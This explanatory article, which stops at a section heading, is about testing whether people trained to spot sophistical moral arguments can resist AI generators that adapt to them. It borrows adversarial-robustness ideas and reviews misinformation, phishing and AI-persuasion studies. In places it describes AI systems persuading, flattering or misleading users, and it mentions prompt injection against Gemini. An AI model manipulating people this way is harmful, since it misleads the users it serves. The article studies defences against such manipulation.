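# Testing Whether Trained People Can Resist AI Arguments That Adapt to Them

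## What is being tested, and what makes an adversary adaptive?

People can learn to judge arguments better. Logic textbooks have long taught students to recognise fallacies, and courses in ethics and critical thinking teach them to check whether the reasons offered for a moral conclusion support it. To find out whether such a course worked, a researcher usually gives every student the same set of good and bad arguments and counts how many they judge correctly. But an AI system can write many versions of an argument, find out which ones people accept, and write more like those. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) cites experiments in which leading AI systems were more persuasive than expert human debaters who had prepared and had money at stake. A good score on a fixed set therefore doesn't show how well the same students would do against a system that someone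 has tuned to fool them.

### A sound argument and a sophistical one

Suppose Mara's brother asks to borrow her savings to pay for a holiday. One friend argues:

> Mara needs the money for next month's rent. Her brother can do without a holiday, and she never promised him a loan. So she does nothing wrong if she refuses.

Another friend argues:

> The money belongs to Mara, so she has a right to refuse. A person who does what she has a right to do does right. So she does nothing wrong if she refuses.

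The conclusion is the same, and most readers will probably agree with it. But the argument from rights gives no reason to believe it, because "right" changes meaning partway through. A right to refuse means that nobody may force Mara to hand the money over. Doing right means acting as one morally should, and people often have a right to do things they should not do. Changing the facts exposes the trick. If Mara had plenty of money and her brother needed an urgent operation, the argument from rent and holidays would fail, but the argument from rights would stay exactly the same. An evaluator, meaning a person who judges whether an argument is sound, has to catch the shift in "right" even though the conclusion seems fine.

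Philosophers call this kind of flaw equivocation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives a working definition of a fallacy as an argument that seems better than it is. Aristotle had already set out, in *On Sophistical Refutations*, to discuss arguments that "appear to be refutations but are really fallacies instead". Similarly, a sophistical argument looks sound but has a flaw that removes its support for the conclusion, whether or not the conclusion is true.

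Logicians call an argument "sound" only if its premises are true and its conclusion follows necessarily from them. Few everyday moral arguments meet that standard, and the argument about Mara's rent does not, because it leaves out a premise about what family members owe each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a looser standard from the logicians Johnson and Blair, who ask whether the premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient for it. This standard is more useful for moral arguments, and it catches flaws that a check on logical form would miss. The encyclopedia gives the example of an argument that capital punishment is wrong because it requires an act of murdering human beings. If murder is wrong by definition, the conclusion follows, but the premise assumes that an execution counts as murder, which is the point in dispute.

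How an argument looks depends on who reads it. Johnson wanted to drop appearance from the definition of a fallacy because this dependence makes the definition subjective. In a test of evaluators, the dependence is hard to avoid and rather important. An argument that fools a first-year student may look silly to someone who has just spent a term studying equivocation, so a generator has to produce a different argument to fool the second person.

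### Flawed arguments and false conclusions

Evaluators can easily confuse a bad argument with a wrong conclusion. The Association for Psychological Science's *What Is Logical Isn't Always True* gives an example: every psychological scientist does empirical work, William James did empirical work, so he was a psychological scientist. The premises and conclusion are all true, but the premises would also be true if James had been a chemist, so they do not establish the conclusion.

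Psychologists call the resulting error belief bias, and it can be very large. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) reproduces the figures from a well-known 1983 experiment in which Evans and colleagues asked people whether short formal arguments were valid. People accepted 92% of the invalid arguments when the conclusion was believable and 8% when it was not. They accepted 92% of the valid arguments with believable conclusions and only 46% of those with unbelievable ones. The arguments concerned things like cigarettes and addiction, so the percentages should not be applied to moral arguments, but the lesson for building a test still holds. If every flawed argument in the test ends in a repugnant conclusion, evaluators can score well by consulting their opinions and ignoring the reasoning. The test therefore needs plausible but flawed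 arguments for conclusions that the evaluators like, and sound arguments for conclusions that they dislike.

The test also needs to have participants judge only whether an argument is sound, not whether it is convincing. In *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025), a study of AI systems as moral assistants, raters scored AI-written moral reasoning from 1 (flawed) to 4 (convincing). That scale may suit the study's purpose, but it has no score for a sophistical argument, which is both flawed and convincing.

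The generator is the person or AI system that produces the arguments. A fixed pool is a set of arguments that the generator wrote before the evaluators' training began and that nobody changes in response to the evaluators. *MoReBench* (2025), a set of materials for assessing moral reasoning in AI systems, contains something close to a fixed pool. Human experts wrote arguments of low, medium and high quality about what someone should do in 30 morally ambiguous cases. The experts wrote these arguments to check a scoring scheme, and a low-quality argument need not be deceptive, but a course designer could use the same method. Someone must still decide which arguments are flawed, and good moral reasoning can be hard to distinguish from rhetoric that merely justifies a verdict.

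### Four tests, from easy to hard

After a group finishes a course based on a fixed pool, a researcher can test the group in four ways. The group passes a test if it separates sound from flawed arguments better than untrained people do on the same items.

The easiest test reuses the training items, and a pass shows that people remember them. Someone who recalls that the argument about Mara's rights was bad will reject it without thinking about the word "right". Studies outside ethics have used similar designs. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, describe a large study of an online misinformation game in which players rated the same five news items before and after playing.

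A harder test uses fresh items, which are new arguments from the same generator with no further optimisation. Evaluators can't pass it by remembering particular arguments, so a pass shows that they learned something general. But they could get the same score whether they learned to track the meaning of key terms through an argument or only noticed a pattern in the generator's output, for instance that its flawed arguments tend to be shorter or often use a certain phrase.

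The score also depends on how good the generator is. *Truth or Sophistry?* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models resist fallacious arguments, compared two generators using the same questions and the same models under test. Fallacious arguments written by DeepSeek-R1, a model specialised for reasoning, were considerably more effective than those written by GPT-4. The test used AI systems and mostly factual questions, so the size of the gap means little for people judging moral arguments, but the choice of generator probably matters for people too.

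The next kind of item is optimised against untrained people. The generator might write 200 flawed arguments, show them to readers who have never taken the course, and keep the 20 that most of them accept. Passing a test made of these items is stronger evidence of resistance than passing one made of fresh items, because these arguments are known to deceive ordinary readers. But selecting items that fool untrained people artificially lowers the untrained group's score, which makes the course look more effective than it is. The selection also doesn't account for what the course taught. If the course dwells on equivocation, and most untrained readers fall for equivocation, the generator will fill the test with the flaw that the trained group can spot.

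The hardest test uses items optimised against the trained people. The generator keeps whatever arguments get past graduates of the course. If they catch equivocation, it will drop it and move to flaws that the course treated lightly, or it may give a fallacious argument the features that graduates have learned to associate with careful reasoning. A pass shows that this generator, with the time and information it had, could not erase the advantage of training. A failure shows that the advantage depended on something an opponent could find and avoid.

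The order of difficulty holds only if the generator puts the same effort into every test. Arguments made with little effort to fool trained people may be easier to resist than arguments made with great effort to fool untrained people. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a paper on attacks against image classifiers, recommends running many attacks and scoring the defence against whichever attack works best on each image. The equivalent here would be to let the generator reuse any argument from the easier tests that still works.

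### What makes an adversary adaptive

An adaptive adversary is a generator that changes its arguments in response to what the evaluators have learned or how they respond. Only the last of the four tests uses one. The idea comes from computer security, specifically from work on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a machine-learning system err. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) describe adaptive adversaries as ones adapted to the specific details of a defence, with the aim of refuting the claims made for it. Many defences had failed soon after publication, which they attributed largely to the difficulty of evaluating security properly. They warn against testing a defence only with existing attacks, which were built to beat other defences. Withstanding attacks that do not adapt, they write, is "necessary but not sufficient".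 *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), on stopping Google's Gemini models from obeying instructions hidden in the text they read, criticises many academic evaluations for still using attacks that do not adapt.

*The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) distinguishes two abilities that "adaptive" covers. The first is knowing how the defence works and having the means to get round it. The second is tuning the attack based on the responses it gets. With human evaluators, a generator has the first ability if it has read the syllabus and the second if it sees which arguments people accepted and revises accordingly. It can have either ability without the other. It may have read the course materials but never see a verdict, or it may find the graduates' weaknesses from thousands of verdicts without any information about the course. Since people are slow and expensive to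 ask, a generator may also practise on a proxy evaluator, a model or rule that stands in for them.

*Obfuscated Gradients* counts an attack as adaptive only if the attacker builds it after the defence is complete. If the defender then changes the defence, the attacker must start again with knowledge of the new version. For a course, this means that teaching must finish before anyone starts optimising the arguments. A researcher who sees the graduates fail, adds a lesson on the flaw they missed, and retests with the same arguments is again testing them against a fixed pool.

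Carlini and colleagues also ask defenders to state a threat model, which sets out the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal here is to get flawed arguments accepted as sound. On knowledge, they follow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which defenders assume that the attacker knows how the defence works and keep secret only small things that are easy to replace. A course for thousands of people would be hard to keep secret anyway, though a researcher could reasonably withhold who will sit the final test. The main capability is the attack budget, which limits how many candidates, queries or training steps the generator may use, or how much money it may spend. Unless the budget is stated, readers can't tell whether graduates resisted ten attempts or ten thousand.

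The analogy with image classifiers is weak in one respect. Someone attacking a classifier usually has to keep the changes to a picture very small, so that a picture of a cat remains a picture of a cat. No similar limit ensures that a flawed argument stays flawed. A generator rewarded for acceptance might repair the flaw, and evaluators who then accepted the argument would not be making a mistake.

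### Measuring discrimination

The obvious score is the fooling rate, the share of flawed arguments that evaluators accept as sound. It is not enough by itself, because an evaluator can bring it to zero by rejecting every argument. Signal detection theory addresses this problem. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) describe its model in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*. Each argument seems more or less strong to the evaluator, and she accepts those above some cut-off. Sound arguments seem stronger on average, but some flawed arguments seem stronger than some sound ones. If she raises the cut-off, she accepts fewer flawed arguments but also fewer sound ones. To accept fewer flawed arguments without losing sound ones, she must get better at telling the two apart.

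Let H be the share of sound arguments that she accepts and F the fooling rate. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z gives the point on a standard bell curve (centre 0, standard deviation 1) that has a given share of the area to its left. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is about 0.84, and z(0.20) is about −0.84. Discrimination, d′ (read "d prime"), is the distance between the average strength of sound arguments and that of flawed ones, in standard deviations. When d′ is 0, the evaluator cannot tell them apart. Response bias, c, is the position of her cut-off. It is negative if she leans towards accepting arguments and positive if she leans towards rejecting them. Trippas, Handley and Verde (2014), in *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning*, apply the same two formulas to judgements of whether arguments are valid.

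Suppose that before training a group accepts 80% of sound arguments and 40% of flawed ones. Then d′ is 0.842 − (−0.253), or about 1.10. Two different courses might change the figures like this:

| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.10 | −0.29 |
| After course A | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.68 | 0.00 |
| After course B | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.10 | 0.29 |

Both courses halve the fooling rate, so they look equally good by that number alone. But Course A taught people to tell flawed arguments from sound ones, while Course B made them more suspicious of both. After Course B, people reject twenty more of every hundred flawed arguments and twenty more of every hundred sound ones. Rejecting sound arguments is harmful in moral matters, because people who do so will not correct their mistaken views. Misinformation researchers have had the same dispute about their training games.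 Stafford traces it in *Helping people spot misinformation*, from a 2023 finding that the games merely made people more suspicious to a 2025 reply that claims they improve discrimination.

The percentage of correct verdicts is a simpler measure, but Stanislaw and Todorov warn that it too mixes skill with bias. It works in the table, where it is 70% before training, 80% after course A and 70% after course B. But someone with the same d′ of 1.10 who accepts 95% of sound arguments will accept about 71% of flawed ones and get only 62% right.

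The training gain is trained evaluators' discrimination (d′) minus that of untrained people on the same arguments. If graduates of course A score 1.68 and untrained people score 1.10, the gain is about 0.6. This comparison matters most once someone optimises the arguments, because harder arguments can lower both groups' scores. Suppose that on a new set of arguments the graduates fall to 0.90 and untrained people fall to 0.30. The gain is still about 0.6, even though the graduates now make many more mistakes. If both groups fall to 0.70, the gain is zero. A researcher should report the fooling rate and each group's d′ beside the gain, since graduates can show a large gain and still accept half of the flawed arguments.

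If a group accepts none of the flawed arguments, which happens easily with a small pool, z(F) is minus infinity and the formula breaks down. A common repair adds 0.5 to each count of acceptances and 1 to each number of arguments, so that none out of ten becomes 0.5 out of 11. Another problem is that d′ is unbiased only if the perceived strengths of sound and of flawed arguments both follow bell curves of the same width. Trippas, Handley and Verde wrote in 2014 that data often violate the equal-width assumption. In 2018, Trippas, Kellen and colleagues pooled 22 studies with 993 people and found no systematic departure from it for formal syllogisms. The assumption might not hold for moral arguments, but a researcher can check by asking evaluators how confident they are in each verdict.

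### Two senses of "lasting"

When researchers claim that training has lasting effects, they usually mean that the effects persist over time. They bring people back after a month or a year, give them new items, and measure how much of the gain remains. People may lose the gain by forgetting what they learned, and a refresher lesson may be enough to restore it.

A gain can also last in the sense that it survives a new opponent, which is separate from whether people remember the training. People who remember the whole course could still lose their entire advantage the day it ends if a generator has already found the kind of flaw that the course left out. A delayed test on fresh items cannot detect this failure. People might also resist an adaptive adversary in the week after training but forget most of what they learned within a few months, which an immediate test against that adversary cannot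 detect.

Carlini and colleagues say a defence stands "the test of time" if it holds up against people who later try to break it. They argue that the only way to show that it might is to attack it now as such a person would. In everyday speech the phrase suggests slow wear, and outside the laboratory trained people face both threats at once. A year after the course, they will have forgotten part of it, and anyone who wants to fool them will have had a year to learn what works.

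## Do people trained on fixed examples judge new ones better?

Training on fixed examples sometimes helps people judge new ones, but the improvement is usually small, and part of the apparent improvement is only greater suspicion. Direct tests with moral arguments are hard to find. Most of the evidence comes from online games that teach people to spot misinformation and from workplace training against phishing (emails that trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password). Researchers in both fields have run large trials and still disagree about whether the training works.

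### Inoculation

Many of the misinformation games rest on inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire proposed in 1961. McGuire thought that people could build resistance to persuasion by meeting a weak version of an argument and learning how to answer it, much as a vaccine uses a weakened virus to prepare the body for the real one. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, set two conditions for calling something inoculation. It must warn people that somebody may try to manipulate them, and show them weakened examples of the manipulation together with ways to recognise and refute it, so a list of tips does not qualify. A course that takes students through a fixed pool of flawed arguments and explains each flaw comes close to meeting both conditions.

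The best-known example is Bad News, a free browser game developed by Roozenbeek and van der Linden, who published its first evaluation in 2019. The player runs a fake news site and wins followers by using six techniques, including impersonating people, discrediting opponents and spreading conspiracy theories. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham report in *Re-Examining the Bad News Game* that over a million people have played it. Its designers have described it as a "broad-spectrum vaccine against misinformation", broad because it teaches techniques rather than particular false stories. In theory, someone who has practised discrediting an opponent will recognise the same trick in a new story.

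Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, cites a 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains for the even stronger claim that inoculation gives "umbrella protection", meaning that people also resist arguments the treatment never addressed. If that were true of sophistical moral arguments, a course would not have to cover every kind of flaw.

But resisting an argument is different from judging it correctly. Classical inoculation, as Komissarov notes, protects an attitude that someone already has. Suppose Mara's brother is sure that she owes him the loan, and a researcher inoculates him against being talked out of it. If he then dismisses the argument that Mara needs the money for rent, the researcher records a success, even though the argument was good. So umbrella protection could mean that people have become better at noticing many kinds of flaws, or that they have become harder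 to persuade of anything. Komissarov wants to extend inoculation to the ways AI systems mislead their users, such as flattering agreement and false authority, and he describes that use as empirically untested.

### The dispute over misinformation games

In early evaluations of Bad News, players rated the reliability of some headlines, played the game and rated headlines again. They trusted the false ones less the second time, which seemed to show that the game worked. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham objected that average ratings mix discrimination with response bias. They reanalysed five studies of Bad News and a similar game called Go Viral! using receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curves, which measure the two separately.

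If players rate each headline from 1 (unreliable) to 7 (reliable), a researcher can count every rating of 4 or more as a verdict of "true" and work out the share of true headlines and the share of false ones that get that verdict. She then repeats the count with cut-offs of 5, 6 and so on. Each cut-off gives one point on a graph, with the share for true headlines on the vertical axis and the share for false ones on the horizontal axis. If players only become more suspicious, their points move along the same curve, but if they get better at telling true headlines from false ones, the curve bows further towards the top left corner. The area under the curve is 0.5 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who separates the headlines perfectly.

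When the true and false headlines were comparable, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found, neither game improved discrimination. Players just called more of everything false.

Seabrooke and colleagues point out that subtracting the average rating of false headlines from that of true ones does not solve the problem. If players already rate false headlines close to 1, the lowest rating, growing suspicion can lower only their ratings of true ones. The difference then shrinks even though players can tell true headlines from false ones as well as before.

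A separate group at the University of Victoria in Canada reached a similar result with new data in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023). Four teams of undergraduates each repeated a 2020 experiment in which people played either Bad News or Tetris. The original used 18 false tweets but only 3 true ones, too few to show much about belief in true tweets. The student teams used 24 false and 8 true. Across the 353 participants, players of Bad News lowered their belief in false tweets by 0.58 standard deviations and in true tweets by 0.51. (These figures are Cohen's d, a general measure of the size of a change, not d′.) The game had no detectable effect on the area under the curve. In a Bayesian comparison of the two groups after play, the data were about eight times more likely if the game had no effect on discrimination than if it had one. One of the four teams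 found a slightly larger drop for false tweets than for true ones, but this pattern did not hold in the pooled results.

Two studies in the reanalysis had found the opposite, but Seabrooke and colleagues think both have flaws. The first evaluation of Bad News, with about 14,000 players, showed a small gain in discrimination (d = 0.17). But the researchers had made up the false headlines, while the true ones had been widely reported. Players rated the true headlines near the top of the scale before playing, so the comparison was uneven from the start.

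The other exception was a study of 1,002 people from Indian universities, which showed a larger gain (d = 0.45). Everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, always in the same order, so an easier second set would have made people seem to improve even if they had learned nothing. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the study with 150 people of Indian nationality, gave half of them the sets in reverse order, and found no significant change in discrimination or bias. Participants who saw the original order also showed no significant change in discrimination, though they did become more suspicious. The replication was itself limited because each test contained six false headlines and only two true ones. Seabrooke and colleagues also chose the sample size to detect an effect of about 0.30, so they could have missed a smaller improvement.

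Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026) later reached the opposite conclusion in a much larger reanalysis, *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, which pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They report that both games and videos consistently helped people tell reliable news from unreliable news, without making them more suspicious overall.

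### Why the reanalyses disagree

Part of the disagreement may be due to sample size. Seabrooke and colleagues list fourteen earlier experiments on Bad News and report the change in discrimination for fifteen groups of players. Fourteen of the fifteen changes are positive, but almost all are 0.20 or less, and many are too small to be statistically significant in a single experiment. Someone who looks at each experiment separately will mostly conclude that there was no effect. Simchon and colleagues used a hierarchical model, which estimates an effect for each experiment and a common effect across all of them, so it can detect a small improvement that recurs. The two sides may therefore disagree less about discrimination than their conclusions suggest.

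The findings differ more on suspicion. Most of the groups in the list became clearly more suspicious after playing, which is hard to reconcile with a pooled result of no added bias. One possible reason is that people grow more suspicious when they rate headlines twice, even if they don't play the game. In one experiment from 2021, players shifted towards suspicion by 1.40 standard deviations and the control group by 0.55, so the players' shift alone would overstate the game's effect. Rating headlines twice can't be the whole explanation, because the Victoria teams had a control group too, and Bad News still made people more suspicious than Tetris did.

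The treatments also differ. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham examined two games, while Simchon and colleagues included videos, which may affect suspicion differently. Studies of the game "Bad News" may also have used different versions, since its makers update it from time to time.

Van der Linden, who helped create Bad News, co-wrote the favourable meta-analysis. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham wrote the critical one, and they also co-wrote the failed Indian replication with one other researcher. Each side therefore has a public position to defend, though this doesn't show that anyone made a mistake. The Victoria teams belong to neither side, and their result is closer to the critics'. On balance, inoculation as a whole seems likely to produce a small average gain in discrimination, but a gain from Bad News alone is doubtful.

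These studies provide only limited evidence about how well people judge new items. In ten of the fourteen experiments, people rated the same headlines before and after the game. This is less of a problem than testing people on the items they trained on, because nobody had told the players which headlines were false. Only three experiments used different headlines after the game, and one of those was the Indian study with the fixed order.

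Moral arguments also differ more from the training than these headlines did. Readers can sometimes tell whether a headline is true from what they know about the world or from the style of the writing. Neither helps much against the argument about Mara's right to refuse, because every premise sounds sensible and the conclusion is probably correct.

### Adding feedback

Bad News on its own gives players plenty of practice at producing misinformation but little at telling it from real news. Leder and colleagues, who include both creators of the game, tested whether adding an exercise at the end would help. Players rated the reliability of a headline and chose which manipulation technique it used, if any. They then learned whether the headline was real, whether their rating was right, and which technique it used.

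The two laboratory experiments had 191 and 321 participants. In the first, everyone rated a set of posts, played the game and rated a second set, and half of them got feedback on the second set. A week later, everyone rated the first set again. The feedback group therefore had to apply what it had learned to posts it had seen once before but received no feedback on. Across the two experiments, people who got feedback were more accurate a week later, about both real news and misinformation, than people who only played the game. A course on moral arguments would ideally produce the same pattern, because a shift towards suspicion would have made people less accurate about real news.

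Leder and colleagues ran four more experiments inside Bad News and a similar game, Harmony Square. They could not assign players at random, so they compared people who played at different times, with and without the feedback exercise. Feedback again improved discernment, mainly because players got better at recognising real news, but the gains were small. In the largest of these samples, with 2,558 players, discrimination rose by 0.06 standard deviations with feedback and fell by a non-significant 0.05 without it, according to figures collected by Seabrooke and colleagues. Suspicion grew in both groups, but less than half as much with feedback (0.16 against 0.35). In two other Bad News samples, discrimination rose by 0.06 and 0.19.

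Feedback probably matters for moral arguments too, because a student who sees only flawed arguments can do well by learning to reject every argument. That stops working if she also sees sound arguments and finds out when she has wrongly rejected one.

### Teaching people about AI and about fallacies

These experiments used fixed headlines. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) instead tested training against AI systems that try to get something from a person through conversation.

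Their tutorial, LLMimic, has people play the role of a large language model being trained. They first predict the next word in a text, then imitate example answers, and then choose which of two responses would earn a higher reward. In the parts about persuasion, players write messages to persuade people about losing weight, for instance, and see how a model can use emotional appeals and personal details. A control group watched an 11-minute video about the history of AI.

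Each participant then interacted with one of three AI agents. One asked for a donation to the charity Save the Children. Another tried to get money by any means, without a specific cause. The third helped people book a hotel and marked certain hotels as "Featured". Fan and colleagues counted participants as persuaded if they paid either of the first two agents anything or chose the hotel the third promoted.

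Among the 274 people in the analysis, those who had done the tutorial had lower odds of being persuaded (odds ratio 0.58, 95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.96). If 50 out of 100 untrained people were persuaded, this ratio would mean that about 37 out of 100 trained people were. The upper end of the interval is close to 1, which would mean no effect, so the true reduction could be very small.

This doesn't show that people learned to tell good requests from bad ones. The persuasion rate fell in all three scenarios, including the one with the genuine charity. Refusing to donate isn't a mistake in itself, but people who had learned the difference should refuse the swindler more often without refusing the charity more often. A general reluctance to follow an AI system's suggestions would produce the same overall result. With about 46 people in each combination of training and scenario, the study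 was also too small to support firm conclusions about differences between the scenarios.

Fan and colleagues do offer some evidence that trained people responded more selectively. Among people who paid, those who had done the tutorial gave more to the charity on average ($71.81 against $62.54) and less to the swindler ($43.18 against $60.82). But these averages leave out everyone who refused, and the tutorial affected who refused. If it led less generous donors to refuse, for example, the average donation would rise even if nobody gave more.

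The agents also did not adapt to the training. Fan and colleagues built them with ChatGPT-4o and told them to tailor their messages to each person's demographic details. The agents could respond to what someone said during a conversation, but trained and untrained people met the same agents, and nobody revised them to exploit gaps in the tutorial or to learn from the people who had refused. The study therefore tested the training only against agents whose design the researchers had fixed in advance. Participants also met the agent in the same session as the tutorial, so we don't know from this study whether the effect lasted until the next day.

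Teaching people about fallacies is closer to the subject matter of a course on moral arguments. In *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) built LFTutor, an AI tutor that uses Socratic questioning, asking students to defend their reasoning instead of telling them the answer. It divides an argument into a claim, the grounds for the claim, and the warrant, the assumption that links the two. In one example, a student thinks a candidate is unfit for office because the candidate's friend has been involved in scandals. The weak point is the warrant, that a friend's scandals reflect on the candidate, so the tutor asks for cases in which the friend's behaviour harmed the candidate's work.

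The tutor chooses its response based on what is missing from the student's reply. If the student wants to know what the flaw is, the tutor explains it. If she gives no evidence, it asks for some. If she has evidence but doesn't link it to the claim, it challenges the hidden assumption. It tries to refute her argument only when the argument is complete. Ordinary chatbots had done this badly in a pilot study with simulated students, where more than half of the conversations contained no explicit challenge to the student's reasoning.

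Shi and colleagues evaluated LFTutor with simulated students and with 20 people, who talked to it and then rated it against ordinary language models. It did better than those models in both evaluations. But the scores measure how well the tutor taught, for instance whether it stayed on topic and held its position, not how well students judge arguments they have never seen. A student might enjoy a searching conversation about the candidate's friend and still accept the argument about Mara's rights later. Testing for this would require measuring the training gain on fresh items.

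### What the phishing trials add

Phishing trials have an advantage over most of the studies so far because people don't know when they are being tested. An employer sends its staff a fake phishing email during an ordinary working day and records who clicks. Many employers also use embedded training, which shows anyone who clicks a page explaining the mistake.

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues report a randomised trial of embedded training with over 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health. Each employee received one simulated phishing email a month for eight months, drawn from ten lures. Four groups got different kinds of training when they clicked, some general and some about the email that had fooled them. A fifth group saw only an error page.

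The trained groups clicked less, but only by an average of 1.7 percentage points. Click rates varied far more between lures. About 1.8% of recipients clicked on a request to update their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on a notice about a change to the vacation policy. The failure rates for some of the lures, broken down by training, were as follows.

| Lure | No training | Range across the four trained groups |
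|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.62% | 1.52–2.41% |
| Login account | 3.44% | 0.97–1.27% |
| Building evacuation | 11.67% | 8.25–9.32% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.39% | 16.37–20.07% |
| Dress code | 29.96% | 26.88–27.41% |
| Vacation policy | 31.02% | 29.85–31.99% |

If the hospital had trained everyone, with the vacation notice sent before the training and the login email after it, failures would have dropped from about 31% to about 1%, and the training would have seemed very effective. But untrained people also failed less often on the login email, at 3.4% compared with 31% on the vacation notice. If the emails had been sent in the reverse order, the same training would have seemed to make people much worse at spotting phishing. Ho and colleagues conclude that a phishing trial needs an untrained group, and they note that research and practice rarely include one. For a course on moral arguments,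 the same mistake would be to compare students' scores on one set of arguments before the course with their scores on a different set after it.

The table also shows how much the measured benefit depends on the lure. Training cut failures on the login email by about two thirds but made almost no difference on the vacation notice. Training did not always fail on the hardest items, since the trained groups did about three points better on the dress code email, which was nearly as effective as the vacation notice. Testing the training with only one of these emails would have given a misleading figure.

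The average effect may have been small because people ignored the training. Over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and fewer than a quarter of the people who saw the material formally completed it. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*, the university's own account of the trial, adds that a third closed the page immediately. People who completed interactive training were 19% less likely to click on a later lure, but they may have been more careful to begin with. A student on a course in moral reasoning will presumably spend more than ten seconds on it, so the trial is weak evidence of what a serious course could achieve.

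*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) reports a second trial, with 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company. Before the test emails went out, one group watched training videos and took a quiz, and another did the same and then practised on sample emails with immediate feedback. Among trained employees, 10.5% clicked on the test email, compared with 9.8% of the untrained, a difference that was not statistically significant. Low engagement is a less convincing explanation for this result than for the first trial's, because the analysis included only people who had completed their part of the trial. However, the company wanted nearly all of its staff trained, so the control group had only 462 people, and a modest effect in either direction remains possible.

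Rozema and Davis also had security staff grade each email beforehand on the Phish Scale, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. An email is rated harder if it has fewer warning signs, such as spelling mistakes and odd links, and if it fits better with the messages employees usually receive. People clicked on 7.0% of the easy emails, 8.7% of the medium ones and 15.0% of the hard ones. The click rate was therefore eight points higher for hard emails than for easy ones, while training raised it by less than one point.

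*Does Phishing Training Work?* (Rozema and Davis, 2025), a poster that appears to report interim results from this trial, covered about 4,000 employees. It found that people who did the interactive training reported phishing emails to the company 37% more often than the control group, and it listed "Training has an impact!" among its key findings. That result did not hold in the full sample, where the interactive group reported 9.9% of the emails and the control group 8.9%, a relative increase of about 11% that was not statistically significant. Harder emails drew more clicks in both the poster and the full sample.

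The phishing trials count clicks on fake emails but not how often trained staff also ignored genuine ones, a weakness of any test that reports only a fooling rate. Clicking on a link is also a quick decision in a busy inbox, whereas an evaluator can read a moral argument slowly and reread it. The result from the hospital's vacation notice therefore does not show that a course on equivocation would add only two points. The warning about test material still applies, because the choice of arguments may affect the result more than the teaching does.

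### How quickly gains fade, and whether boosters help

In several studies that Ho and colleagues summarise, people scored better on security quizzes right after training but were back to their old level four to five months later. In another study, the improvement was gone after one month. Leder and colleagues describe similar fading with inoculation. A 2021 study found that the effect fades unless people rehearse what they learned, and two 2024 studies found that it can fade rapidly if the treatment includes no exercise to strengthen memory.

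Such an exercise can be as simple as rating some headlines after the game. Researchers also use these ratings to measure whether the game worked. People who take a test straight after training may remember more a month later because of that test. A study that tests everyone immediately and again after a month could therefore overestimate how long the training lasts for people who are never tested. One remedy is to have some of the trained group skip the first test.

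Besides the embedded training, every employee in the hospital trial had to complete a security course once a year. At any moment some had just finished it and others were overdue, so Ho and colleagues could test whether its effect faded over time. They found no significant relationship between how recently someone had taken the course and whether they clicked. This could mean that the benefit never fades or that there was never a benefit. Since security knowledge faded within months in the earlier studies, the course probably did little to stop people clicking.

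*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a trial of boosters. It studied continuous phishing training over 12 months among more than 1,300 employees in 20 organisations, who received over 13,000 simulated emails, or about ten each. Anyone who did something unsafe had to take a short training session before going back to work, according to Help Net Security's *What keeps phishing training from fading over time* (2025). Unsafe actions fell by roughly half within six months and then levelled off.

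That is more encouraging than the hospital result, and mandatory sessions may well work better than a page that people can close. But a fall over time is weak evidence unless an untrained group receives the same emails, because lures can differ so much. The study also does not show that a booster can restore a lost skill, since employees who get a lesson after every mistake might simply keep the skill. To test that, a researcher would have to train people, wait until their gain had shrunk, give a randomly chosen half a refresher, and test everyone on fresh items.

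Even if a refresher improves people's results, it might not restore what the course taught. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a study of embedded phishing training by Lain and colleagues, points out that seeing training material after a mistake also reminds people to be careful. The reminder can lower click rates for a while even if nobody has learned anything. According to Ho and colleagues, the study found that people who received training did no better than people who received only an email warning them of the consequences of further mistakes. A refresher on moral arguments could work in the same way, by warning people that someone is about to try to fool them. They would reject more flawed arguments the next day, and perhaps more sound ones too. The researcher could test for this by giving a third group only a warning, and checking whether the refresher improves people's ability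 to tell flawed arguments from sound ones more than the warning does.

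## Why might a gain vanish when arguments are optimised against the evaluators?

A refresher may help people who have forgotten a course, but it won't help much against a generator that has learned to get past what the course taught. A generator can do this through selection, by writing many arguments and keeping those that people seem most likely to accept. It can also use cue removal, learning what makes trained people suspicious and leaving it out. Selection can work on anyone, while cue removal works mainly on people who have taken the course, so the two can affect the training gain differently.

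### Selection

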